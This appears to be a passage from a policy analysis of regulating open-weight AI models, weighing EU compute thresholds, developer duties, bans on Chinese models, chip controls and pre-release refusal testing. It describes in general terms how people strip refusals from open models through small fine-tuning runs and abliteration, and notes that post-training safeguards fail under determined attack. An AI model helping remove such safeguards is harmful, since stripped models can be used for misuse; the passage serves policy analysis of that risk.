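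The EU's threshold exempts a small business that adapts a model to its own documents, but it also exempts nearly everyone who removes safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens to attack their filtered models, which had trained on 550 billion. To count as providers under the EU's threshold, they would have needed about 183 billion tokens, roughly 600 times as many. Removing refusals by abliteration takes hardly any training. Computing power is therefore a poor measure of how much protection someone has removed from a model, although it is a reasonable measure of how much ability they have added.

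A lower threshold would cover more of the people who publish stripped models, but it would not make them easier to find. There are at least a thousand of them, and they may be anonymous, live abroad or be unable to pay a fine. A regulator would have to identify each one and then show that the change had made the model more dangerous. By then, the three accounts that supply most of the compressed copies might already have distributed the model.

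Putting the duty on the upstream developer avoids this search, but developers mostly don't know how to fulfil it. Williams and colleagues suggest, for example, that upstream developers could restrict which modifications people make. No post-training safeguard has reliably survived a determined attack, so for open weights such a duty would probably mean filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data or not releasing the weights. Direct duties are more promising for companies that sell products built on open models. A regulator could require these companies to repeat a standard refusal test after fine-tuning, which would catch safeguards they had weakened by accident.

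### Which aims each measure serves

A ban on business use mainly protects American AI companies from cheaper competitors, as Amodei acknowledges. Brookings compares it with the heavy US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which have raised prices, and warns that such bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. The House committees also want to avoid depending on China, and recall that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks. That is a serious argument for keeping Chinese models out of power stations, but it has little to do with whether a criminal can download one.

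Chip controls and action against distillation only give defenders more time. The Commerce Department has already tightened its chip rules, but action on distillation still depends largely on the closed developers' own defences. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that a House proposal from April would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models and consider sanctions against them. Sacks has since suggested that the developers' technical defences could reduce the need for the government to step in.

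Testing before release is meant to reduce misuse. It could achieve more than any other measure considered here if it were required in the developer's country and a failed test could stop the upload. Congress could impose this requirement on American developers, subject to the First Amendment, but only Beijing could impose it on Moonshot and Z.ai. Rules for hosts would be the next most useful measure. They would deter casual attackers and give investigators some records, but a skilled attacker would avoid them by running the model on rented chips.

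*Open Questions On Open Weights* recommends against spending political capital on an immediate ban. Its author doubts that open-weight AI is sustainable in the long run but would rather wait for this to become clear. Closed models have been about six months ahead of open-weight ones, which would leave time to see a danger coming and prepare for it. Waiting is sensible for dangers that people can recognise and repair in six months, but it is much less reassuring for biology, where Amodei expects a defence to take years and the weights would already be public when the warning came.

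### What advocacy could cost a leading developer

Anthropic wants open-weight developers to adopt its safety methods, but its desire for governments to restrict some of what they do could make them harder to persuade. A developer that suspects Anthropic of trying to shut it down may distrust an Anthropic method that makes training more expensive, particularly if Anthropic later asks regulators to require it.

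There are some signs of strained relations. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes new hostility in Silicon Valley over the July letter. Nvidia launched an Open Secure AI Alliance with 37 members in July, and The Next Web noted that Anthropic had not joined. Its members build and secure open models, so the alliance would be an obvious place to promote something like GRAM. Restrictions can also become a selling point for rivals, as the Fable shutdown did for Z.ai, whose shares rose 33%.

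But evidence is lacking that any of this has changed what developers put into their models. The July dispute evidently did not stop three Z.ai employees from recommending data filtering, and citing Anthropic's work on it, in the framework they helped write, which they finished after GLM-5.3's release. But a recommendation takes far fewer resources than a training run, and someone else at the company may make the decision about the training run.

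Advocating mandatory testing could even lead more developers to adopt safeguards, because a developer that expects such testing gains more legal protection from a safeguard and so has a reason to add it early. This should work best on American developers such as Amazon and Reflection, which a US law would cover. Chinese developers would feel the same pressure only if Beijing adopted similar tests, and Anthropic's support for chip controls probably makes its advice on testing less welcome there.
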